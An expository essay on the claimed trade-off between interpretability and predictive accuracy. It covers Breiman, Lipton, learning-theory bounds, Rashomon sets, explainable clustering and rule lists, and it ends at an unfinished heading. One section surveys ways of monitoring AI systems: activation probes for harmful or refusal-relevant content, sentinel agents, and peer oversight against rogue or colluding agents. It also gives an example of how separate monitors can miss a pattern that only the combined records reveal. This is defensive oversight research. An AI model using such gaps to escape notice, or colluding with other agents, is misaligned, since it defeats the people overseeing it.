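# Does Interpretability Cost Performance, and Can Distributed Monitoring Avoid the Cost?

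## The claimed trade-off, what Lipton wrote, and what distributed monitoring means

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model works, or why it gave a particular output. A model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It might take bank records and forecast default, or take a stretch of text and predict the next word. A three-line rule list that sorts loan applicants by income and past arrears is a transparent model, because a person can follow its workings from input to output. Nobody can do that with a neural network that has billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People who want to understand such a network usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour that leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also try to make a network interpretable by design, which means training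 it under a constraint meant to keep its workings understandable.

The claimed trade-off is that more interpretability means less predictive performance. Some people say that a model people can understand must predict less well than the best opaque one, which a single good counterexample would refute. Others say only that understandable models often predict less well with available methods. Testing this weaker claim requires measurements, and the answer may differ between kinds of problems.

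### Where the claim comes from

The best-known early wording of the claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict." His main evidence came from decision trees, which he had helped to develop. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, in which each answer determines the next question or the final prediction. A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 such trees, each built with some randomness. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

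Breiman supports his grades for prediction with a comparison of the two methods on ten data sets, in which the forest made fewer errors on every one. The error fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Even in the founding example, then, the size of the penalty depended heavily on the problem. Breiman also grew his single trees with CART, a 1984 procedure that chooses its questions by rules of thumb. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this left open how well the best possible small tree would have done. Breiman gives much less evidence for his grades for interpretability. He offers an anecdote about explaining a large tree on delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges. As he left, he heard one of them say that the slow district the tree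 had identified was no surprise.

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and understanding the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better, but wrote that from a goal-oriented point of view "there is no Occam's dilemma." He advised building the most accurate model first and then finding out why it works. He tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. Logistic regression, a readable method that turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, predicted survival with 17.4% error, and a random forest with 12.3%. To learn which variables the forest depended on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients left out of the tree-growing and measured how much the error rose. Two variables stood out, and a forest using only one of them still had just 14.3% error. According to the logistic regression's weights, two other variables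 mattered most, but a regression on only those two had 22.9% error.

In this case, an opaque model followed by a simple test gave better information about the disease than the readable model. However, the test only ranks variables and does not trace how a hundred trees reached their vote on one patient. Breiman's paper is a source for both the claim that there is a trade-off and the most popular proposal for avoiding that trade-off.

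The picture of this trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military. Its 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, refers to "an inherent tension between machine learning performance (predictive accuracy) and explainability." It adds that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are often less accurate. The passage cites no experiment. DARPA wanted to ease the tension, and one strategy it proposed to fund was inferring an approximate, explainable model of any black box from its outside behaviour.

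A chart that accompanies the programme places families of methods on two axes, learning performance and explainability, with neural networks towards one end and decision trees towards the other. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha called it "a notional graph," and by then they wrote only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between the two. Rudin, who calls the necessary trade-off a myth, reproduces the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) and objects that it "was not generated by any data" and that its axes have no quantities. The chart therefore shows what the programme's planners believed, but it is not evidence that they were right.

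### What Lipton wrote

Writers sometimes wrongly attribute the trade-off to Zachary Lipton too, a computer scientist who was at the University of California, San Diego when he published a short workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton begins by complaining that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they seem to mean different things by it. He questions the belief that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable while deep neural networks are not. He argues that the answer depends on which kind of interpretability one means, and he separates transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc interpretability (what else one can learn from it).

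Simulatability is the strictest kind of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with five inputs qualifies because it needs only five multiplications and a sum, but one with ten thousand inputs does not. For this reason, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, and he adds that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree. A large model may still take little work to use. Nobody can hold a tree with thousands of questions in mind, but a prediction for one patient may require answering only a dozen of them.

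Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, as does the question "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" in a decision tree. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote that researchers could not guarantee this for deep learning. He also wrote that humans have none of these kinds of transparency, although people commonly regard human decisions as explainable.

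What people do have, on his account, is the post-hoc sort. He lists four forms of it:

- Text explanations put a decision into words. In one project Lipton describes, researchers trained one model to choose actions and another to describe its strategy, using explanations that human players had given. The words may sound right and still fail to describe how the acting model decided.
- Visualisations turn what a model has learned into pictures. One group kept altering an image so as to strengthen chosen nodes in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared across it, probably because the classifier had seen so many animals in training.
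- Local explanations cover one input and its near neighbours. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output. After a change to a single pixel the map may look very different.
- Explanations by example point to similar cases: the model classes this tumour as malignant because, in the network's internal numbers, it lies close to certain other tumours.

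Lipton writes that this form of interpretability lets people interpret opaque models after the fact "without sacrificing predictive performance." This is nearly true by definition, since explaining a model without changing it leaves its predictions unchanged. But the explanations may not be good. Lipton warns that a developer who adjusts them until users are satisfied may end up, intentionally or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations." He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where appeals to leadership or originality have sometimes hidden racial or gender discrimination. The later journal version, also called *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that work on verbal explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness," sometimes by just asking people which explanations they preferred.

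Lipton also warns that transparency can conflict with larger aims, which may be what readers remember as the trade-off claim. For example, a push for transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short run but hold back better health care in the long run. He therefore thinks anyone who gives up predictive power should have a good reason for wanting a transparent model, and he does not count an institution's prejudice against unfamiliar techniques as one. He assumes that transparency sometimes reduces accuracy, but he does not say that it always must. He came closer to that claim in an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, where he observed that trees usually rival other methods only when hundreds or thousands are combined, and that insisting on a single tree "may come at the expense of the model's accuracy." That remark is about only one method, and in the rest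 of the post he argues that large linear models may be no easier to understand than networks.

The trade-off that Lipton does describe is between two kinds of transparency. Deep networks tend to work on raw or nearly raw inputs, which mean something to a reader. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match their performance, and a weight on an engineered input may mean very little. Choosing the linear model keeps algorithmic transparency but loses decomposability. Lipton cites earlier work of his own in which linear models approached the performance of a neural network only by giving up decomposability. A linear model with readable inputs would have been less accurate, so the example gives the trade-off claim some support, for one definition of interpretability and one task. His demand that every claim about interpretability "fix a specific definition" matters because a finding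 that interpretability lowered accuracy by two points means little until one knows how the researchers measured interpretability.

### Inside a language model

Breiman and Lipton had fairly small prediction tasks in mind, but much of the current dispute concerns large language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while processing an input. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at the end of each, so a single token produces about 655,000 activations, not counting those inside the layers.

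After the last layer the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions over a body of text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, using natural logarithms. A lower loss means better predictions. To find out whether an interpretable language model predicts less well, researchers can compare pretraining loss, as Breiman compared error rates.

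There are several ways to read activations. The logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents as a window onto the intermediate layers, applies the model's last conversion early. It takes the activations h at some layer and computes

z = W · LN(h) + b

where LN is the model's final rescaling step, W the matrix that normally produces the scores, and b a constant. The result z is a set of scores, as if the network had stopped at that layer, and by going through the layers in order a researcher can watch a prediction take shape.

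A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) use the activations of one layer near the middle of the network. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of these activations and converts it into a probability.

Individual activations are hard to read directly. Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis), and single neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists both among the field's main difficulties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning. Its training balances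 rebuilding the original activations accurately against keeping nearly all features at zero for any input.

### Three meanings of distributed monitoring

Probes and lenses do not change the model, and an engineer can install as many as the hardware allows. The proposal to avoid the trade-off through distributed monitoring builds on this. Distributed monitoring means watching a model or system from many points instead of requiring the model itself to be transparent. The term has no settled meaning, and researchers doing related work often use other names.

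An older use comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor receives events from a running program and checks them against a specification. The verdict is that the program complies, that it violates the specification, or that it is too early to tell. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) deals with systems that have no central observation point. Each monitor has only a partial view, so the monitors must communicate to reach a verdict. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) notes that arranging monitors in a hierarchy can save a good deal of communication compared with sending every event to a single central monitor, because a local monitor can often settle its part of the question alone.

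In work on AI, one meaning of distributed monitoring is reading activations across the processors that host a single model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, too much for a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, so engineers split the model's matrices across several cards. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, explain that this leaves the activations in fragments on different cards, and that the software discards them as the model generates text. Their system wraps the layers in code that saves the activations of each new token, and it applies the logit lens only when the text is complete. The monitoring is distributed because the model is split up, and a single processor large enough to hold the whole model would yield the same readings.

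Distributed monitoring can also mean placing many small monitors at different points inside a model, where using many points is supposed to reveal something that fewer would miss. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3, covering the attention and MLP parts as well as the running total that passes from layer to layer. They found that the places where a behaviour is most visible need not be the places where intervening changes it most. Someone with lenses on only one type of component could have missed this. Monitors can also differ in what they detect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covers monitors for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and compliance with requests the model should refuse, at six layers between the 4th and the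 24th. A single monitor can also draw on many points, as do the probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), which combine activations from different tokens and layers into one classification.

In the remaining sense of distributed monitoring, agents or subsystems watch one another. Agents are programs built on AI models that take actions and send each other messages. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), dedicated agents inspect the other agents' messages and can flag them, block them or call in a person. In another design, the working agents monitor each other. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) defines k-oversight as having at least k agents responsible for every harmful outcome. Its example is a company that lets an agent decide which lake each factory pollutes. With one agent in charge, a single error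 can kill the fish. Protecting against k colluding agents takes (k+1)-oversight, so two-oversight protects against one rogue agent.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "distributed monitoring" for a weakness. In its example, separate systems monitor separate departments of a customer-service operation. General support passes on 13% of its cases instead of the usual 12%, technical specialists pass on 19% instead of 18%, and each system treats the change as noise. Meanwhile, some cases circle between departments and occupy five agents where one or two should have been enough. Only someone who combined the records would notice. *Sentinel Agents* makes a similar case for a separate monitoring layer, because each agent has access to only its own part of the conversation. Both are arguments about design, and the customer-service figures illustrate a possible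 failure without showing how common it is.

The meanings also differ in how closely they relate to interpretability. Reading activations, on one card or many, gives evidence about what happens inside the model, whereas agents that check each other's messages observe behaviour. A company could therefore run an excellent system of peer oversight without anyone understanding how its models work.

### Three costs

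The claimed trade-off is that altering a model, or choosing a different one, for the sake of interpretability lowers accuracy, which appears as higher test error or higher pretraining loss. When Lipton says that post-hoc interpretation sacrifices no predictive performance, he rules out only this drop in accuracy.

Runtime overhead is the extra time, memory or computing that monitoring adds when a model is in use. A monitor can leave every output unchanged and still make a service too slow or too expensive to run. The overhead depends partly on how the monitor is built. A second language model that checks every request needs its own full run each time, while the probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* reuse activations that the serving model already computes.

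The third drawback is that an explanation can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and matching the model's outputs does not guarantee it. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race could match most of the model's predictions even though the model does not use it.

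All three costs can be assessed for a single instrument, the logit lens. Recording activations for it changes no parameters, so the model predicts as well as before. The recording and decoding take memory and time. The readings may be wrong, because early layers may not hold information in the form that the final conversion requires. Desai and colleagues call this problem basis drift. They credit Belrose and colleagues with a partial remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer and brings the intermediate readings closer to the model's final output.

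## What theory says about restricting a model to be interpretable

Requiring a model to be interpretable leaves fewer models to choose from. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model fitted to a sample will predict new cases, has long covered how the size of the set of models affects prediction, and much of it applies whatever one means by "interpretable". Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) use it in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* to work out when the restriction reduces accuracy. They assume only that somebody can sort the available models into interpretable ones and the rest, and do not try to define interpretability themselves.

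### Interpretability as a constraint

Let H be the set of models a learning procedure can choose from, and H_I the subset that somebody judges interpretable. If H contains decision trees of every size, H_I might contain only those with at most four questions on any path. If H contains neural networks, H_I might contain only those without a hidden layer, which are linear models. The judgement can also rest on people's reactions. For image classifiers, H_I could contain those whose most influential image regions look sensible to a group of annotators. The choice of H_I must not use the training examples, because the mathematics treats the two as independent.

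The risk R(h) of a model h is the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Write B(H) for the lowest risk of any model in H. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

B(H) ≤ B(H_I)

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model cannot have lower risk than the best model overall, though the two risks may be equal. This part of the trade-off claim follows from logic alone and would hold for any subset of models, however chosen.

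In practice nobody knows which model in H is the best. A learning procedure sees m training examples and, in the simplest case, picks the model ĥ that makes the fewest errors on them. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of that model into two parts:

R(ĥ) = B(H) + (R(ĥ) − B(H))

The approximation error, B(H), is the share of cases that even the best model in the set gets wrong. The rest of the error is the estimation error, which arises because a model can do well on a limited sample by luck. A lucky fit is more likely when the set of models is larger.

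The estimation error is at most 2g, where g is the largest gap between any model's error rate on the sample and its true risk. The chosen model's risk is at most g above its error rate on the sample. That error rate is no higher than the best model's, which is at most g above the best model's risk. Restricting H to H_I cannot increase g, because every model in H_I is also in H.

With far more examples than H requires, the estimation error is small for both sets, so the restriction noticeably worsens performance only if H_I contains no model about as good as the best in H. With fewer examples, the restriction may reduce estimation error by as much as it raises approximation error, or by more, in which case the interpretable model predicts better. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that "we can find almost any type of tradeoff".

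The number of examples needed to choose a model from H depends on H's capacity. For a finite set, capacity is roughly the logarithm of the number of models. For an infinite set, a common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can divide three points in all eight ways (unless the points lie in a row) but can never divide four points in all sixteen. Some sets have an enormous VC dimension, but on the data that actually occur, their models are unlikely to fit well just by luck, so restricting such a set reduces estimation error only slightly.

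### A worked example

For a finite set of |H| models, one can put numbers on this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ best risk + 2√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed model, the chance that its error rate on the sample differs from its true risk by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). The chance that this happens for at least one of the |H| models is at most |H| times that bound. Setting this larger bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root, and the factor of 2 is the one in 2g.

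Suppose that H contains 2^1000 models, one for every setting of a thousand switches, and that the best of them has a risk of 5%. H_I contains 2^20, or about a million, and its best has a risk of 7%. With δ = 0.05 the bounds are:

| Training examples | Bound on risk when choosing from H | Bound on risk when choosing from H_I |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 7.1% |

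With 100,000 examples, the interpretable set has a much better guarantee, even though its best model is two points worse. With 100 million, the allowance for luck has almost vanished, so the two-point difference gives the unrestricted set the better guarantee. The two guarantees are equal at about 2.5 million examples.

These figures are upper bounds on risk, so the example shows how an interpretable model can perform better but doesn't establish that it will. A model chosen from H on 100,000 examples might have a risk of 6%, which is lower than the risk of any model in H_I.

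The bound can also greatly overstate the larger set's estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a set contains a model with almost no errors, the estimation error may shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity and m is the number of examples. For a capacity of 700 and 100,000 examples, C/m is 0.7% and the square root is about 8%. For an interpretable set with a capacity of 18 but no near-perfect model, the square root would still apply, giving about 1.3%. Ignoring constants, the larger set would then have less of both kinds of error. An interpretable set is thus least likely to match the larger set's accuracy on problems that a complex model can solve almost perfectly.

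### Readable rules that are hard to find

So far the learner has always found the model with the fewest errors on the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues use a textbook example to show that finding it may be harder when the model must be interpretable. A lender might approve anyone who has a steady job and no arrears, or owns a house and has savings, or has a guarantor. Logicians call a rule with three alternatives like these, each made up of one or more conditions, a three-term DNF formula. Suppose such a rule fits the data perfectly, so that requiring one adds no approximation error. Even then, unless RP = NP, no algorithm can solve the general problem of learning such rules, and present its answer as a three-term rule, in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables n. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems widely thought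 to have none.

The task becomes easy if the answer can take a less readable form. Any three-term rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. A programmer can create a new variable for every such triple, which makes (2n)³ variables, or 8 million when n is 100, and then quickly learn which of them belong on the list. The resulting model may have too many conditions for anyone to follow. It also needs more training data, since the number of examples required for the guarantee grows with n³ instead of n. Requiring a readable rule here increases the computing time for training, but it reduces accuracy only if the developer gives up the search and settles for a worse readable rule.

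The most questionable part of this framework is the yes-or-no judgement of which models belong in H_I. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which models are interpretable. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) count a model as interpretable to a particular user if that user, after translating the inputs into familiar terms, would reason to the same output. If this works for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. On this view, H_I depends on the user and on how strict the standard is. The inequality B(H) ≤ B(H_I) holds for every H_I, but the size of the gap may differ, so there is no single performance loss from requiring interpretability.

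### Many good models

The size of the gap depends on the data and can't be determined from the inequality alone. Cynthia Rudin's group offers a general reason to expect a small one. Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error on the training data is within some margin θ of the lowest. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of H that belongs to this set.

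If many models are good, a simple one is more likely to be among them. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If there are 100,000 models in total and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 will contain a good one with more than 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must have 5,156 models for the same probability.

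In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so the more useful theorem relies on two other conditions. For every good model, there must be a simple model with similar outputs. The loss, which measures error, must also change only gradually between neighbouring models. If both conditions hold, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping regions of a certain width that fit inside it.

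Either condition can fail. The simple models may all be in one region of H, far from the good ones. Or a good model may have a simple neighbour with much higher error, because the loss jumps between them. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify with the methods and data sets that people use in practice.

One of the approximation results they list suggests that requiring a readable decision tree is more likely to hurt performance when there are many inputs. A decision tree computes a piecewise constant function, which gives the same answer everywhere within a region. If a space with d inputs is divided into N fixed regions, the bound on the error in approximating a smooth function shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving that bound takes four times as many regions with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. With many inputs, a class of trees large enough to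 approximate every good model might therefore contain few that anyone could read. This is less of a worry for a table with a handful of informative columns than for an image with thousands of pixels.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a quick way to guess whether the Rashomon set is large, which is to run several standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and see whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the set is probably large, and the slow search for a simple and accurate model is more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, so the search may still fail.

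### Why noise favours simple models

Data about people are often very noisy, meaning that the recorded outcome depends partly on chance or error. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why simple models do well on so many such problems. To see why this might be true, suppose two models misclassify 5% and 7% of cases, and each recorded outcome is then flipped with a probability of 20%. Measured against the resulting records, the error rates are 23% and 24.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. The variance of the error on a single case also increases, by a factor of about 3.7 for the first model and 2.8 for the second, so a sample of a given size is a less reliable guide to which model is better.

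Semenova and colleagues describe a path in four steps:

1. Noise in the outcomes raises the variance of the loss. They prove this for several kinds of noise.
2. Higher variance widens the likely gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the gap and moves to a simpler class. In a simulation on four real data sets, the tree depth that did best in such checks fell as the researchers added noise.
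4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler one may do as well.

A simpler class has fewer models, but a larger share of them can be good. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallower trees, under assumptions about the quality of the features and the purity of the leaves. They found the same pattern when they computed ratios for trees and linear models on 19 data sets. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, they prove directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the ratio.

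They conclude that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate on noisy, high-stakes problems. Their theorems support a weaker claim because, as they acknowledge, the link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments. The effect of noise also depends on the amount of data. With enough examples, an analyst can tell good complex models from lucky ones even when outcomes are noisy, and the pressure to simplify fades. The argument is therefore weaker for a developer with trillions of words of training text than for a hospital with a few thousand records.

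If the noise comes from clerical errors, the model with 7% error still gets two more patients in a hundred wrong than its rival, however the two compare on the faulty records. A "simpler" model in this sense also may not be understandable. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but usually leaves every input in the model, so with ten thousand inputs it still fails Lipton's test of whether a person can work through it.

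### The price of interpretability

Another approach is to choose a definition of interpretability and calculate how much accuracy is lost by requiring it. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) observe that people read a model piece by piece, a linear model one weight at a time and a tree one question at a time. They therefore treat each model as the end of a path of such steps. For each required level of interpretability, they look for the model with the lowest error. Plotting the lowest error against the level gives a curve that shows how much accuracy is lost as the requirement gets stricter.

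Their toy example predicts children's ages from height and weight, both standardised. The best linear model multiplies height by 2.12 and subtracts 0.94 times weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The best model with only one coefficient uses height and has an error of 0.42. If interpretability means having few coefficients, making this model more interpretable raises its error by 0.17.

But the two-coefficient model is awkward to explain one step at a time. Introducing the weight coefficient of −0.94 first gives an intermediate model in which heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74. Introducing the height coefficient first gives an error of 1.13. A reader who wants each step to be as accurate as possible would start with the best height-only model and then add weight, ending with an error of 0.39. So the same two-coefficient format adds no error under one definition of interpretability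 and 0.14 under another. Bertsimas and colleagues include a parameter that slides between the two definitions and leave the choice of its value to the user.

A price calculated this way can never be negative, because it is measured on the data used to fit the models, and restricting the choice of models cannot improve the best fit to those data. The price could be negative on new data, for the reasons Dziugaite and colleagues give.

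### A proved price: explainable clustering

For one task, clustering, researchers have worked out almost exactly how much worse the results can get, at worst, when the model must be interpretable. Clustering means sorting unlabelled data points, such as a supermarket's customers, into k groups. The k-medians method picks k centres to minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre, where distance is the sum of the differences on all features. The groups can be hard to describe because membership may depend on every feature at once.

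Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, call a clustering explainable if a decision tree with k leaves, one for each cluster, produces it. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, so at most k − 1 comparisons explain why a data point is in its cluster. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best unrestricted one, on the worst possible data set. For two clusters, they proved that this ratio is at most 2 and at least 2 − 1/d, where d is the number of features. For larger k, their upper bound is proportional to k and their lower bound to log k.

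Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, closed most of that gap. They proved that the price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

which the literature writes as 1 + H_{k−1}, where H is a harmonic number and has nothing to do with a set of models. This comes to 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data sets on which every tree costs at least (1 − o(1)) ln k times the optimum, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as k grows. Since the upper bound also grows like ln k, the two agree for large k except for smaller terms.

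A simple algorithm achieves the upper bound. It starts from any ordinary clustering and makes random cuts that each separate some of the centres, until every centre has its own leaf. The sum in the bound can be seen in an example where a data point is at a distance r from its own centre and the other k − 1 centres are much further away, at a distance D, each along a different feature. Random cuts fall more often in long gaps than in short ones, so while j far centres remain, the chance that the next cut separates the point from its own centre is about r/(jD). When that happens, the point ends up at a distance D, which adds about r/j to its expected distance. Summing over j from 1 to k − 1 and adding the original r gives r times the bound. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

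*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent has since proved that an algorithm that makes no random choices can reach the same guarantee when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

The penalty for requiring explainability depends heavily on the task. It grows far faster with k for k-means, which minimises squared distances. Gupta and colleagues showed that the penalty there lies between a multiple of k and a multiple of k ln ln k. It also depends on what counts as explainable. According to *SpEx* (2025), a richer kind of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, which removes the penalty, but such a tree is arguably harder to understand.

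These are worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data sets often have good explainable clusterings. But they also proved that good ones can be hard to find. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree whose clustering error is within about half of ln k times the best tree's. A poor tree-building method can also make the loss from interpretability look larger than it is. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a data set with two dense clouds of points and two distant outliers. ID3, a standard tree-building procedure, splits the clouds first and so separates the outliers from each other. Its error grows without limit as the outliers move away, although a better tree of the same size handles the data easily. Rudin similarly objects to Breiman's comparison because CART may not find the best small tree.

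### When a trade-off arises

The clustering theorem concerns how compactly a tree can group known data, not how well a model predicts new cases. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict for prediction in general. They contrast this with fairness, where a theorem shows that certain measures are incompatible with each other. They point out that accuracy has a narrow definition but interpretability is vague or depends on the context, so a general proof is hard even to formulate.

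Grote and Buchholz assume for the sake of argument that the trade-off exists, and ask what a trade-off requires. Two aims must conflict, and the choice between them must be hard, with each option better in some respect that matters. The conflict may disappear when the data come as a table of meaningful features, as in Rudin's work on predicting rearrest. They consider this a limited exception, because machine learning brings its largest benefits where the data are likely to be unstructured. In other cases, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, the conflict remains but the choice is easy. AlphaFold's users want accurate hypotheses that they can check by experiment, so they have good reason to prefer it to a readable decision tree, even though they lose understanding by doing so.

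In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) writes that a trade-off arises "when no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate models", where the accurate models are those within some tolerance of the best. In the worked example, where the best risks were 5% and 7%, there is a trade-off if the tolerance is one percentage point but none if it is three. People who agree on all the measurements may therefore still disagree about whether there is a trade-off, because they differ over how much accuracy matters for the task.

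Fazelpour adds that not every method of interpretation restricts the choice of model. Many post-hoc methods work with any model, and for these Fazelpour, like Lipton, sees no trade-off with accuracy but questions whether the explanations are reliable. A demand for certain kinds of information can still restrict the choice indirectly. For example, doctors who need reliable confidence intervals may push developers towards linear models, for which the theory is firmer.

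## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

Theory doesn't establish how large the accuracy gap between transparent and opaque models is on any real problem, so researchers have to measure it. Most of their comparisons use tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a named feature, such as income. People already understand the columns, so a model that works directly on them may be readable, and researchers can compare it with an opaque model on the same task.

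### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. It is sparse if it has few rules. Rudin gives an example, fitted to records from Broward County, Florida, that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
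3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 30-year-old with one prior offence matches none of the first three lines, so the prediction is no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible rule list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without evaluating them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

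A generalized additive model adds up one contribution from each feature. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. In logistic regression every f is a straight line. An additive model lets the lines bend, so that risk can fall until the age of 40, say, and then rise.

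Suppose a lender's model has a constant of −2.0. For one applicant, the curves give +0.4 for income, +1.1 for two missed payments and −0.3 for six years in the same job. The sum is −0.8, and 1/(1 + e^0.8) gives a 31% probability of default. If the missed-payments curve is −0.5 at zero, the same applicant with no missed payments would have a sum of −2.4 and an 8% probability of default. The lender can read the effect of the missed payments directly from the model.

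An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose curves come from boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In ordinary boosted trees, which programs such as LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost produce, a single tree may combine several features, and nobody can follow hundreds of such trees at once. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature, so all the trees for income add up to one income curve. It can also include terms for some pairs of features, each readable as a heat map. It cannot capture patterns that depend on three or more features jointly.

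### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

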